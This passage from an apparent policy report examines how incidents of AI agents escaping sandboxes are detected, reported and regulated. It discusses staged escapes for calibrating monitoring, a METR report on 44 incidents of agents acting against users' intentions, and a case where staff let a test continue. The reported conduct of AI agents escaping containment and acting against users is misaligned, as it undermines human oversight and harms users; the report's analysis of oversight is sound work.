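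Counting reports can make a company look less safe because it monitors more closely. Suppose company A has 50 escapes in a year and detects 90 percent of them, while company B has 100 and detects 20 percent. A reports 45 escapes and B reports 20, so B looks more than twice as safe although it had twice as many escapes. Outside evaluators could correct for this by staging escapes without warning the monitoring staff, then dividing each company's reports by the share of staged escapes it caught. If A caught 18 of 20 and B caught 4 of 20, the estimates would be 45/0.9 = 50 for A and 20/0.2 = 100 for B. This works only if the staged escapes are about as hard to detect as the real ones.

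### The conditions for learning

| Condition | What serves it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody records the event | The EU code's record-keeping; evaluators inside companies | A duty to report harmless escapes |
| Reporters have protection | Bans on retaliation in California and Illinois | Immunity for a company that reports its own near-miss |
| An independent person investigates | METR's proposal; a board like the NTSB | Any law that requires it |
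| Lessons cross company lines | Published investigations | A duty to warn other developers |
| Authority to stop is settled in advance | Only what companies promise in their own frameworks | A rule on which events must stop a test |
| The fix addresses the class of event | Root-cause analysis under the EU code and in METR's proposal | A check that the repair works |
| The lesson is kept | Yearly audits in Illinois, in part | A test of old repairs on each new model |

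Publishing lessons doesn't ensure that developers apply them. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents at major developers had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta contributed to it. A month later OpenAI's on-call staff let ExploitGym continue. They may not have read the report, or they may have thought their case was different. The yearly state summaries will contain less detail than METR's report did. The EU code's drafters expected its strictest rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, so a detailed account could identify a company without naming it.

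No law or proposal here deals directly with the decision to stop. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a pause. The act does require large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and breaking one can bring a penalty. If OpenAI put its new 30-minute rule into its framework, staff who ignored it could expose the company to a lawsuit. But a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company with a vague framework is therefore safer from penalties than one that commits to stopping after a particular kind of alert.
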